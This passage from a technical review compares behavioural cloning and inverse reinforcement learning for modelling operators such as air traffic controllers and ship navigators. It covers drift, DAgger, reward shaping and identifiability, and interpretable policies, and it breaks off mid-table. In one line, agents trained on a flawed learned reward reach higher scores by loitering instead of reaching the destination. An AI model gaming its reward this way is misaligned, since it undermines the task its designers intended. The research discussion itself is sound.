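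For methods that learn a reward while practising in the environment, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a similar result based on the number of meaningfully different reward functions. With only one candidate reward, the method needs no demonstrations and becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a designed reward. The paper's results favour cloning when the policy is simple and consistent but the dynamics are complex and random. When the expert is consistent, halving the error takes about twice as many demonstrations with cloning, and four times as many under the guarantee for the reward-based method.

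These results concern learning to act well. Identifying the reward function is harder, as *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) points out, and demonstrations alone cannot do it. Many reward functions remain possible even when the modeller knows the expert's policy exactly, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. The running example had a unique solution only because its formula was limited to two weights. More of the controller's time would make the estimates of those weights more precise, but it couldn't confirm that the formula was right.

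### When the group model is the better estimate

A personal record is free of other people's habits, but it contains more random error. Suppose a modeller knows the group's rate of wide turns accurately, and it differs from this controller's true rate by d. On average, the personal record has a smaller squared error once the number of encounters exceeds

p(1 − p)/d².

For a controller with a true rate of 75%, the turning point is:

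| Difference from the group | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 75 |
| 10 points | 19 |
| 20 points | 5 |

The group model is therefore better for an ordinary operator with a short record, and the personal model is better for an unusual operator or one with a long record. The modeller doesn't know d in advance, but can estimate how much operators generally differ and combine the two sources.

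Suppose controllers make wide turns in 60% of encounters on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between controllers. Under a standard statistical model, the group's average carries the same weight as 23 of a controller's own encounters. If a new controller makes wide turns in five of six encounters, the combined estimate is 65%, far below the 83% in the controller's own record. After 30 wide turns in 40 encounters, the estimate is 70%. For a geometry the controller has never met, the estimate is the group's rate.

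The group's average predicts an individual's behaviour poorly when operators fall into distinct types. If half of them always turn left and the other half always turn right, no operator matches the group rate of 50%, and a single encounter shows which type a new operator is. The two pilots who hold altitude with different controls are a similar case. Modellers could first sort operators by technique and then use the average for the matching type, much as Tang and colleagues start from similar chess players. For rare emergencies, even that average may come from only a handful of cases.

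## Which models hold up in new situations

Every operator model is eventually used in situations that its training data didn't cover, where copied policies and learned rewards tend to fail in different ways. When a copied policy chooses the actions, it drifts away from the situations the operator demonstrated. A learned reward can fit every recorded choice and still be slightly wrong, and a planner that maximizes it will tend to find the places where it is wrong.

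### How a clone drifts

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much the drift can harm performance. They considered a run of T decisions, each with a penalty of at most 1, and a clone that disagrees with the operator on an average fraction ε of decisions in the situations the operator met. In the worst case, a single disagreement takes the clone into an unfamiliar situation, and it receives the full penalty on every remaining decision.

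Early mistakes cost the most, so the worst arrangement puts all the clone's mistakes at the first decision. An average error of ε over T decisions then means a probability of εT of going wrong at the start, which costs T. The expected extra cost is

εT × T = εT².

With a 1% error and 100 decisions, this comes to 0.01 × 100² = 100, the highest cost possible. A clone that matches 99% of the operator's recorded actions could therefore fail completely, because it might get the first decision wrong in every run. If the clone has a 1% chance of going wrong at each decision, the expected cost is about 37.

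The bound assumes that nobody can correct a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that if the operator could recover from any mistake with a loss of u, the clone's loss is at most uεT, where ε is its error in the situations it reaches by itself. With u = 3, the limit in the example falls from 100 to 3. An air traffic controller can usually correct a slightly late turn with the next instruction, so u is small until the aircraft are close together.

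Ross and colleagues also give an example of drift from the game *Super Mario Bros*. They cloned a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle because its training recordings had no examples of getting out. More recordings didn't help, since the planning program never got stuck. Similarly, an air traffic controller who resolves every conflict early leaves no record of what they would do with two aircraft a minute apart.

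### Asking the operator for corrections

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects the missing examples. The modeller first trains a clone on a recording of the operator doing the task. The clone then does the task, and the operator says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The modeller adds these answers to the data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats the process.

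In a kart-racing game, a person supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 images per lap. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with extra laps, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. By then the person had labelled about 15,000 images, equivalent to 50 minutes of driving at five decisions a second.

DAgger is also hard for people because they steer by watching what their last movement did, and their answers may have no effect on the machine. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten people trained a robot to separate one object from a cluster. With 60 recorded runs, robots trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for robots trained with DAgger. The researchers think participants found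 it hard to label actions afterwards. This was a small pilot study, but that difficulty is a serious problem for a personal model, which depends on the answers being what the person would really do.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the person take over, as in the robot experiments with corrections. The driver keeps full control until the car is safe, and the clone learns only from what the driver does during that time. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a road with parked cars to steer around. Each method started with 10,000 recorded actions from ordinary driving, then received about 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds. The takeover method had fewer collisions and road departures than DAgger or cloning, and its driving was more like a person's.

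Takeovers only work if the operator notices danger in time to act, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. Because people need time to react, the clone is often already making mistakes in the moments just before a takeover, and the modeller shouldn't treat the operator's delay as approval. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) describes a system that deletes those moments from the training data.

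Another way to reduce the burden is to ask for help less often. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when disagreement among several versions of the policy suggests that the situation is new, or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. It saves the operator's time only if the estimates of novelty and of success are both accurate.

### When long runs matter less, and when they matter more

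The quadratic bound treats the clone's error per decision as fixed, but longer demonstrations also contain more decisions to learn from. Foster and colleagues' proof, mentioned earlier, accounts for this and avoids the quadratic penalty.

Their argument is about whole runs. Until the first disagreement, the clone and a consistent operator face the same situations. The chance that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so there is no extra penalty for drift. If that chance is 1%, the clone loses at most 1% of the available reward. A clone with a 1% error per decision could lose all of it.

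Training with the logarithmic loss (the cross-entropy loss used earlier) makes the clone unlikely to disagree with the operator during a run. When the clone uses the same parameters throughout the run, the guaranteed upper limit on the chance of disagreement depends on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the policy, not on the length of the run. Under these conditions, no method of questioning the operator during training can do better in general.

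Foster and colleagues' theory assumes that the clone can represent the operator's policy exactly. If a controller responds to telephone calls that the log leaves out, more data won't remove the error, and the penalty for long runs can return. Corrections are likely to be most useful in that case. In simulations by Laskey and colleagues with a perfect supervisor, DAgger helped simple linear models a great deal, while flexible models learned equally well from ordinary demonstrations. Foster and colleagues' experiments supported their theory, but each clone had the same type of neural network as the expert it copied, which isn't possible when the expert is a person.

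A clone can match a discrete action such as "turn left" exactly, but its version of a continuous action, such as a steering angle, will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the expert is consistent and the system is stable. For example, an error that grows by 5% at each step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

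This happens because the clone is learned without exact knowledge of how the system responds. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems that can't be told apart using the demonstrations. Each is stable on its own and under its own expert, but the steering that suits one destabilises the other. A smooth clone that imitates the demonstrations well must therefore destabilise at least one of the systems. In their test on such a system, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

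The result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, unless the modeller knows the dynamics or the agent can practise in the real system or a simulator. Without that, three changes can help:

- The clone can choose several actions at once and carry them out without looking again, which researchers call action chunking.
- It can use a more complex kind of random policy, such as a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise.
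- The demonstrations can cover a wider range of situations.

The last of these works even for plain cloning. If the system is unstable and the demonstrations are narrow, no method that learns from them alone can avoid the exponential growth. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), studies chunking and exploratory data collection as separate remedies. An engineer could collect exploratory data from a pilot by slightly disturbing a flight simulator and recording how the pilot recovers.

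These results suggest that cloning is safer for modelling an air traffic controller, who chooses among a limited set of instructions, than a driver or pilot, who makes continuous movements. Kloosterman predicted exact headings instead of bins, which loses some of that advantage. None of this applies to a model that only predicts the next action while the operator stays in control.

### Learning the wrong cue

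A clone can also fail because it learned to respond to the wrong cue. Suppose the controller's display highlights an aircraft when the controller selects it, a second before they send a turn instruction. In the recording, the highlight predicts turns almost perfectly, so a clone trained on images of the display may learn to depend on it. When that clone acts by itself, nobody selects an aircraft, so the highlight never appears and the clone never sends a turn instruction.

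Testing on another recorded session won't reveal the fault, because the highlight appears there too. More recordings of the same kind only strengthen the false connection. The copycat problem, in which a clone repeats the operator's last action, is another case of this fault. A modeller can remove inputs that result from the operator's decision, but these aren't always obvious. A closed-loop test is a better check. Corrections on the clone's own runs supply examples of aircraft that need turning but aren't highlighted.

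Reward learning can make the same kind of mistake. If the wide turn always took the aircraft behind the other one, you can't tell from the record whether the controller wanted more separation or preferred to pass behind. Both explanations fit until the controller handles an encounter where the wide turn would take the aircraft in front.

### A wrong model of the person

Inferring a person's goals from their actions requires an assumption about how goals lead to actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies the three usual assumptions. The first is that people always choose the best action. The second, Boltzmann rationality, is that they choose better actions more often, but value each action as though they will act perfectly afterwards. The third, maximum causal entropy, is the basis of the soft value iteration described earlier. It also assumes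 that people choose better actions more often, but that they account for randomness in their later choices when valuing each action.

In their research summary *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) report that a model that assumes perfect choices is highly sensitive to error. Boltzmann rationality tolerates at least moderate errors, and maximum causal entropy lies in between. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor γ or a wrong model of how the system moves, even with unlimited data. The result for γ matters in practice because modellers often choose its value fairly arbitrarily.

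Misjudging how far ahead a person looks can distort estimates of what they value. In the running example, the modeller estimated that the controller values a mile of separation at 0.82 and dislikes a mile of detour at 0.27. Suppose the controller thinks only a few minutes ahead, and half of every recorded detour came later than that. The controller's real dislike of a mile of detour would then be 0.55, and the estimate was about half that because the controller counted only half the miles. Both explanations fit all 80 decisions equally well.

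Now a storm forces aircraft to fly the whole detour straight away. A wide turn offers two more miles of separation for five more miles of detour:

| | Advantage of the wide turn | Chance of a wide turn |
|---|---|---|
| Modeller's estimate | 2 × 0.82 − 5 × 0.27 = 0.27 | 57% |
| Actual controller | 2 × 0.82 − 5 × 0.55 = −1.10 | 25% |

The results use unrounded weights. An advice tool built on the estimate would recommend a turn that the controller would reject three times in four. If the tool could choose among hundreds of routes, it would tend to choose those with long, early detours, because the estimate penalises them too little. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested simulated people, including short-sighted ones. The inferred rewards were far less accurate when the modeller wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when the modeller knew the type of irrationality.

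Researchers disagree about how much small errors matter. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) constructs such a case for continuous actions, in which the person's choice probabilities can be arbitrarily close to the modeller's assumption in every situation while the squared error in the inferred weights exceeds half the largest possible value.

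However, their construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recording, and real people's quirks are unlikely to line up with the log like that. Hong and colleagues therefore add an assumption about smoothness. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Then

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

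where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choices and the modeller's rule, and c measures how sharply the probabilities change with the weights. Halving the divergence halves the limit. In simulated grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including a test with human data, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the reward.

The more optimistic result seems closer to what a modeller would meet in practice, but a good fit to the record doesn't show that the divergence is small. The formula calculates the divergence using the person's true weights, which the modeller doesn't know. In the storm example, the modeller's rule fits the record perfectly with the wrong weights. With the right ones, it would predict wide turns in geometry 1 only 63% of the time instead of 75%. The formula also limits the error in the weights, not in behaviour,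 and Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly amplify small errors in a reward.

### Ships in the Arctic

*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) compared copying and reward learning using position signals from 202 cargo ships and tankers. The ships made 3,186 voyages in the Canadian Arctic between July and October of 2016 to 2024. Sea ice changes from month to month, so a route that was safe in one season may be dangerous in the next.

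The researchers divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 kilometres across. At each step a ship could stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. The models received 20 facts about the ice and weather, the ship's position relative to its destination, and the ship itself. The main test used 41 ships that were not in the training data.

One model learned a linear reward, a weighted sum of the 20 inputs. Another learned a nonlinear reward with a neural network, using a version of the adversarial method AIRL. A third used the nonlinear reward with added "vessel context", eight numbers that the model estimated for each ship from three of its other voyages. The researchers also trained a behavioural clone and two sequence models, which copy actions based on the voyage so far.

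They tested the rewards by measuring how well each model predicted the ships' next moves, comparing whole generated routes with the real ones, and training a new agent from scratch on each learned reward.

| Model | Typical probability given to the actual move | Length of generated routes, compared with real ones | Voyages on which a new agent reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 15% | – | 9% |
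| Linear reward | 17% | 0.77 times | 18% |
| Nonlinear reward | 23% | 12 to 14 times | 59% |
| Nonlinear reward with vessel context | 20% | 12 to 14 times | 59% |
| Behavioural cloning | 28% | not tested | no reward to use |
| Sequence model (transformer) | 39% | not tested | no reward to use |
| Sequence model (LSTM) | 44% | not tested | no reward to use |

(The probabilities are geometric averages, converted from the study's log-likelihoods.)

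The sequence models predicted moves best by a wide margin. This is good evidence for copying an operator's actions when the aim is to predict the next one. But a ship usually keeps its heading, so some of the models' advantage may come from predicting that it will continue on its present course. Nobody tested whether they could steer a ship along a whole route without drifting.

The linear reward predicted moves barely better than chance but produced the most realistic routes. At their furthest point, these routes were about 46 kilometres from the real ones. In the six examples the researchers plotted, they followed the right corridor but never stopped at the destination. Agents trained on the linear reward reached the destination on at most 38.5% of voyages. With more training, this fell to 17.5%, because the agents learned to exploit an error in the reward by loitering in high-scoring areas.

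The nonlinear rewards trained much better agents, but the routes generated directly from those rewards were erratic. An engineer who chose a model by any one of the three tests could therefore end up with one that fails another. Using the standard form of AIRL, which separates the reward for a state from a term that only helps training, raised the new agents' success rate to 81%.

Vessel context made the predictions worse, lowering the likelihood of the actual moves by an average of 16.5% across ships. The context affected the reward, but it mostly repeated facts about the ship that the model already had, and hiding those facts from the model didn't make the context useful. The ships differed mainly in speed, which the models didn't have to predict, and most of that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the ships' routes.

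Several officers take turns on watch on a vessel, crews change, and a company may decide the route, so the study can't show that individual navigators are alike. The Delft experiment did find personal differences between some of its participants. But the vessel study suggests that, before building a personal model, it is useful to check whether working conditions explain the operator's behaviour. For example, a controller who looks unusually cautious may simply work in the busiest sector, in which case a group model that includes traffic levels would probably predict them just as well.

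### When the operator changes

A person can change even when the situation stays the same. The Arctic study partly tests this on 168 voyages from later months, mostly by ships in the training data. The reward models ranked in the same order, and the nonlinear reward predicted moves about as well as in the main test. This is mildly encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of how one person changes during a shift or a career. For the running example, we can work out what each model would do given fatigue, learning and new procedures, but this doesn't show how people actually change.

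Fatigue might make the controller less consistent. If it halved both weights in the reward, the chance of a wide turn would fall from 75% to 63% in geometry 1 and from 90% to 75% in geometry 2. A clone fitted to both fresh and tired sessions would predict a chance between the fresh and tired values, unless its inputs included the time on shift. With reward learning, the modeller could update the forecasts for every geometry by adjusting only the amount of noise, whereas a clone that counts each geometry separately would need new data for each one. But if tired controllers react later or overlook aircraft, extra noise is the wrong correction. An agent trained mainly on a designed reward would not reproduce the effects of fatigue, so it would make a new procedure look safer than it is.

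A controller's old records become misleading as the controller learns. If the controller made wide turns in 60% of their first 200 encounters and 90% of the next 200, a clone fitted to all 400 predicts 75%, which was never the controller's rate. Using only the last 40 encounters removes this error but leaves a typical random error of about 5 percentage points. Reward learning has the same problem if the controller's priorities have changed. If the controller has only become better at judging separation, the modeller may mistake this for a change in priorities.

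Reward learning handles a new procedure better than imitation learning when the procedure changes what is possible but not what the controller wants, as in the earlier example of the closed area. If the procedure introduces a new goal, such as keeping aircraft away from a town at night, the old record doesn't show how much weight the controller will give it. An engineer can add the goal to a designed reward, and the combined model will follow it from the first day. Real controllers may take weeks to drop an old habit, so the model could be useful for advising them but predict their behaviour poorly.

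Using a model can also change how the operator behaves. Kelly and colleagues warn that people adapt their behaviour when they share control with a machine, so a clone trained on that behaviour may not act as they would alone. The same problem arises when a controller often accepts a tool's advice, because new records of the controller's decisions partly reflect that advice.

A modeller can look for changes by calculating the loss on each new session. If the loss rises, estimating the weights again can help identify what changed. If both weights shrink by the same proportion, the controller has probably become less consistent, while a change in their ratio suggests new priorities. However, the controller's weights were still very uncertain after 80 decisions, so one shift would rarely provide enough data to tell a tired controller from one whose priorities have changed.

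## What each model can explain

Treating a change in the reward weights as a change in priorities relies on the common assumption that the weights describe what the operator wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) list interpretability among the usual reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying a policy. But Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining by Imitating* that a reward function explains single actions poorly because it describes the task as a whole, whereas a policy designed for people to read can explain them well.

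They disagree partly because people can want different things explained. If someone asks what the controller in the running example will do in geometry 1, "a wide turn, 75% of the time" is a full answer. If someone asks what the controller is trading off, the answer is that the controller accepts about three miles of detour to gain one mile of separation. A supervisor reviewing an incident wants to know why the controller turned this aircraft at this moment, which may depend on what the controller had noticed by then.

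Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make a similar distinction in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how people choose routes and activities. A policy is enough to predict what people will choose, but a claim about their preferences needs more than a good match to the routes they took.

A model's size also affects how easy it is to interpret. A reward function with two weights is easy to read, but the huge one for Google Maps is no easier to read than a neural network trained by behavioural cloning.

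### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward function always leave the best policy unchanged. An engineer can multiply every reward by the same positive number, or add a shaping term:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the next state, and the potential Φ can assign any number to each state. Course slides from Brown University (2024) explain that when γ = 1, the shaping terms add up to zero if an agent leaves a state and later returns to it, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. Engineers use shaping to help agents learn faster. It is a problem for someone modelling an operator, because they can't tell from the operator's behaviour whether the reward contains such a term.

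For example, divide the wide turn in geometry 1 into two steps, the turn and the return to the route. With the fitted weights, the turn earns 1.65 for two extra miles of separation, and the return costs 0.55 for two extra miles of flying. Now set γ = 1 and give a potential of −2 to being off the route after a wide turn, and 0 to every other state:

| | Reward for the turn | Reward for the return | Total |
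|---|---|---|---|
| Wide turn, original reward | 1.65 | −0.55 | 1.10 |
| Wide turn, shaped reward | −0.35 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| Narrow turn, either reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both reward functions predict a wide turn 75% of the time, but one describes a controller who likes the separation and tolerates the flight back, while the other describes a controller who dislikes making the turn and enjoys the return.

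The difference matters when the task changes. Suppose a new procedure requires the operator to hand the aircraft to a colleague straight after the turn, so the return no longer counts. If the modeller keeps the estimated reward for the turn, the original function predicts a wide turn 84% of the time and the shaped one 41%. Lazzati and Metelli point out that many methods plan with whichever compatible reward function they find, which is optimistic, while planning for the worst one can be too cautious. They propose averaging over a limited set of compatible functions. This is a sensible way to choose an action, but the average isn't evidence of what the operator wants.

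The two-weight formula excludes the shaped version because it has no term for the turn itself. This exclusion comes from the modeller's choice of formula rather than from the data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that behaviour in one environment, however much is observed, can determine the reward at best up to a shaping term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward remains undetermined in situations that never arise while the demonstrator is in control.

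*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits a policy under the soft choice rule. Without the time subscripts, it is

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)],

where ν can be any function of the state. If ν is zero everywhere, the reward is just the logarithm of the clone's probabilities, and it explains no more than the clone does.

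Further assumptions can narrow the choice of reward. The lecture note shows that if the reward depends only on the state, behaviour determines it up to an added constant in some systems, depending on how actions change the state. *Efficient Reward Identification* considers rewards that are zero almost everywhere, or that combine only a few patterns. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one compatible reward by a least-squares rule, which gives the modeller a definite quantity to estimate. These methods produce a single reward but do not test whether it is the operator's.

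*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) argues that whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the modeller will use the reward. Shaping is harmless for planning in the original environment, but it can reverse the apparent reason for an action, which makes it a serious problem for explaining the operator.

### Scale and noise

The size of the weights is also ambiguous. Rawat and Rust write the soft choice rule with an explicit noise level, σ:

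P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ).

Doubling every reward and doubling σ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Weights of 0.82 and 0.27 with σ = 1 therefore fit the controller's record just as well as weights of 1.65 and 0.55 with σ = 2. We can't tell from the record whether the controller cares a great deal but chooses erratically, or cares less but chooses carefully.

Modellers get around this by fixing one number. The running example fixes σ at 1, while Inga and colleagues fixed each person's weight on steering torque at 1. In their results, participant 1's weight on distance from the line was about twice participant 2's. Participant 1 may have cared more about accuracy or less about effort, because only the ratio of the accuracy weight to the effort weight has a clear meaning.

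The balloon experiment by Liu and colleagues has a similar problem. They read the weights as evidence about the psychology of cautious and bold students. But their model also predicted the bold group better, which suggests that this group chose more consistently. Greater consistency alone makes all of a group's weights larger, so the size of each difference is hard to interpret. Consistency can't explain the whole pattern, though, because some of the bold group's weights were smaller.

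### Preference or mistake?

The problems so far arise even when the modeller knows how the operator turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the case where the modeller lacks this knowledge. They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The modeller sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

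Take a controller who always makes the wide turn. These three explanations all fit:

- The controller wants to make wide turns and always chooses the best action.
- The controller wants to avoid wide turns and always chooses the worst action.
- The controller has no preferences and makes wide turns regardless.

The last two explanations are implausible, and the usual way to reject such explanations is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, all three explanations are about as simple as possible, because each needs only a line or two beyond the policy. A realistic explanation, such as that the controller values safety and short routes but turns too late when busy, needs a longer program to specify how large the bias is and when it occurs. Reversing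 the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann prove most of this, but they only conjecture that realistic explanations are complex.

One reply is to add assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann agree is necessary. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and their judgements often match. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, we can safely assume that a controller doesn't want collisions, which rules out the reversed goal of causing them.

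Assumptions like this are less useful in realistic cases. Suppose a controller regularly turns aircraft late. They may prefer to wait because some conflicts resolve themselves, or they may misjudge how fast the aircraft are closing. An advice tool should probably respect the preference but correct the misjudgement. An engineer who knows only that controllers want to avoid collisions can't tell which explanation is right.

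Another reply is to observe the operator in more environments. This helps with shaping, since a recording made under the handover procedure would help show whether the reward for the wide turn was 1.65 or −0.35. More environments can't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the predictions the same in every environment. They can still test a specific suspicion. For example, if a display showed the exact closing speed, a controller who had been misjudging it should turn earlier, while one who prefers to wait should change little.

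Demonstrations from other people may also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives conditions under which demonstrations from a finite number of imperfect demonstrators can rule out every reward function that would make the truly best behaviour look clearly suboptimal. Applying this to a model of one operator requires colleagues who share that operator's goals, but whether they do is part of what the modeller is trying to find out.

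The modeller can also ask the operator about their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this is enough, because people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. An answer is also an action, so interpreting it requires an assumption about how the person's answers relate to their goals. But assuming that a controller answers honestly and has some insight into their own work is much safer than assuming that they never make systematic errors under time pressure. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that goals can't be inferred from a log without assumptions, but it is a much weaker objection to a modeller who states the assumptions and tests the doubtful ones.

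### Policies that people can read

A copied policy can be readable, as with the decision trees that Sammut and colleagues built from pilots' recordings. A supervisor could compare a pilot's take-off rule with the flying manual, though reading all 28 trees in an autopilot would be harder.

A readable rule isn't necessarily the operator's rule. These two trees both reproduce the controller's record exactly:

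- If the wide turn adds at least 2.5 miles of separation, predict it 90% of the time. Otherwise, predict it 75% of the time.
- If the wide turn adds at most 1.5 miles of detour, predict it 90% of the time. Otherwise, predict it 75% of the time.

The trees explain the controller's behaviour with different rules, and they predict different actions in an encounter where the wide turn adds three miles of each. Copied policies therefore have their own version of the non-uniqueness problem, though here repeating one new encounter often enough could distinguish the two rules.

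Trees are less suitable when a decision depends on information that has built up over time. Hüyük and colleagues developed a policy model for this case, called Interpole, and applied it to medical diagnosis. It represents a clinician's belief, b, as a probability for each possible condition. After each test result, the belief changes according to

b_new(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) T(s′ | s, a) O(z | a, s′).

T gives the chance that the patient's condition changes from s to s′, and O gives the chance of seeing result z. Both describe what the clinician appears to believe, which may be wrong. Each action also has a reference point, μₐ, among the possible beliefs, and the clinician is most likely to take the action whose point is nearest:

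π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σ exp(−η‖b − μₐ′‖²).

A larger η means more consistent choices. A similar model of an air traffic controller might place "turn now" at an 80% belief that two aircraft are in conflict and "wait" at 40%. The boundary between the two would be 60%, a figure the controller could discuss.

Hüyük and colleagues fitted the model to records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's research database, who had check-ups every six months. The task was to predict whether a clinician would order a brain scan. The fitted model identified 6.5% of patients as seeming to have been scanned later than the usual policy would recommend, with near-certain signs of decline immediately afterwards. It also classed 19% of scans as possibly unnecessary, because no result would have changed the estimated belief much.

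The readable model predicted about as well as a clone built from a recurrent neural network. It scored 0.60 and the clone 0.61 on a common measure of how well a model separates two outcomes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two inverse reinforcement learning methods scored 0.51 and 0.54. None of the models predicted the clinicians' decisions well, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the fitted beliefs.

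The researchers also consulted nine clinicians in four countries. All nine preferred a display of changing beliefs to a plain history of tests and results, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function. This is direct evidence against the claim that reward functions are always easier to interpret, but the survey was very small, and the display clinicians prefer may not be the one that best helps them understand or predict a decision.

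A simulated doctor provided a stricter test because the researchers knew the true explanation for its behaviour. The doctor trusted negative test results too much, and declared a patient healthy at about 90% confidence. Interpole recovered that threshold. A method that assumed the doctor understood the test correctly estimated the threshold at about 70%, even though the two methods predicted much the same behaviour. Interpole could separate the doctor's mistaken belief from the threshold partly because the simulated doctor reasoned the way Interpole assumes. Hüyük and colleagues claim only to explain how a real clinician is effectively behaving, not to find the clinician's intentions.

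### Dividing a designed reward into parts

Engineers can also explain an agent trained on a designed reward by keeping the parts of that reward separate. Hermans did this for an air traffic agent. Instead of one value for each action, the network learned three, which add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Q_separation(s, a) + Q_path(s, a) + Q_commands(s, a).

Each part of an action's value estimates one kind of future reward. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, but the designer can see what counted for and against it. Ten seconds into one conflict, turning to pass in front of the other aircraft had lower values for path and commands than turning to pass behind, because passing in front would require a longer detour and more turns. These values help explain why the agent passed behind.

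The breakdown also exposed an error. Thirty seconds later, the agent expected a positive future reward for separation, although that part of the reward could never be above zero. The method's developers had seen a similar error and attributed it to the way the training algorithm adjusts its step sizes. Hermans didn't know how else the error would have been found. The agent still avoided conflicts, so a test of its behaviour alone could easily have missed it.

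Hermans also found that the values for commands were generally larger than those for path, which meant that the agent had learned to prioritise using few commands over taking a short route. A designer who disagreed with that priority could change the reward. During training, the error in the separation and command values fell steadily, while the error in the path values fluctuated, which made the path values the least reliable part of the explanation.

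This is good evidence that splitting the reward helps a designer find faults. Hermans didn't test whether it helps a controller understand the agent, and the values explain the agent's choices, not a person's. An engineer knows what the parts of a designed reward are because they wrote them, but applying the method to an estimated reward would be riskier. In geometry 1, the fitted weights divide the wide turn's advantage into 1.65 for separation and −0.55 for detour, but the shaped reward divides the same total very differently.

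### Checking an explanation with the operator

Modellers can check a model's predictions against recorded decisions kept out of training, without needing the operator's account. Tran and colleagues note that this kind of test can't establish that a model has recovered someone's preferences. To establish that, modellers need to change the situation and see what people do, or use data for which they already know the true preferences.

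An operator can check a trade-off if the modeller expresses it in familiar units. For example, a controller can say whether one more mile of separation is worth three miles of detour, but not whether a weight of 0.82 is right. For the answer to test the model, the model must include everything that matters to the operator in that choice, and its estimate must be precise enough for an answer to contradict it. The forecast for geometry 3, based on the controller's 80 decisions, is so uncertain that almost any answer would be compatible with the model. The modeller should also vary the order of the questions, since order can affect the answers.

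The reason for a single action is harder to check because memory fades and people can adopt explanations that others suggest. The modeller should replay the situation soon after the action and ask for the operator's reasons before revealing the model's explanation. With a belief-based model like Interpole, it is better to pause a simulation and ask the operator how likely a conflict seems at that moment. MAHALO studied how controllers react to explanations, which is a separate question from whether the explanations are correct.

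The modeller can then change the supposed reason and see whether the behaviour changes. If the controller makes wide turns in geometry 1 to increase separation, they should make fewer of them when a narrow turn gives the same separation. With the fitted weights, the predicted rate of wide turns falls from 75% to 37%.

If the operator's account and the model disagree, either could be wrong. Sammut's crane drivers couldn't explain their own skill, so a driver's failure to recognise a rule wouldn't show that the rule was false. The best way to decide is to find a situation where the two explanations predict different actions and record what the operator does.

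## How operator data is used in safety-critical control

Suppose an air navigation company has recorded the controller in the running example and wants a tool that suggests turns. The learning method determines what its engineers train, whether they need a simulator and which turn the tool suggests:

| Method | What the operator supplies | What the engineers train | Need for a simulator | What reaches the control loop |
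|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Situations and commands | A policy | Only for closed-loop tests | The command the operator would probably give |
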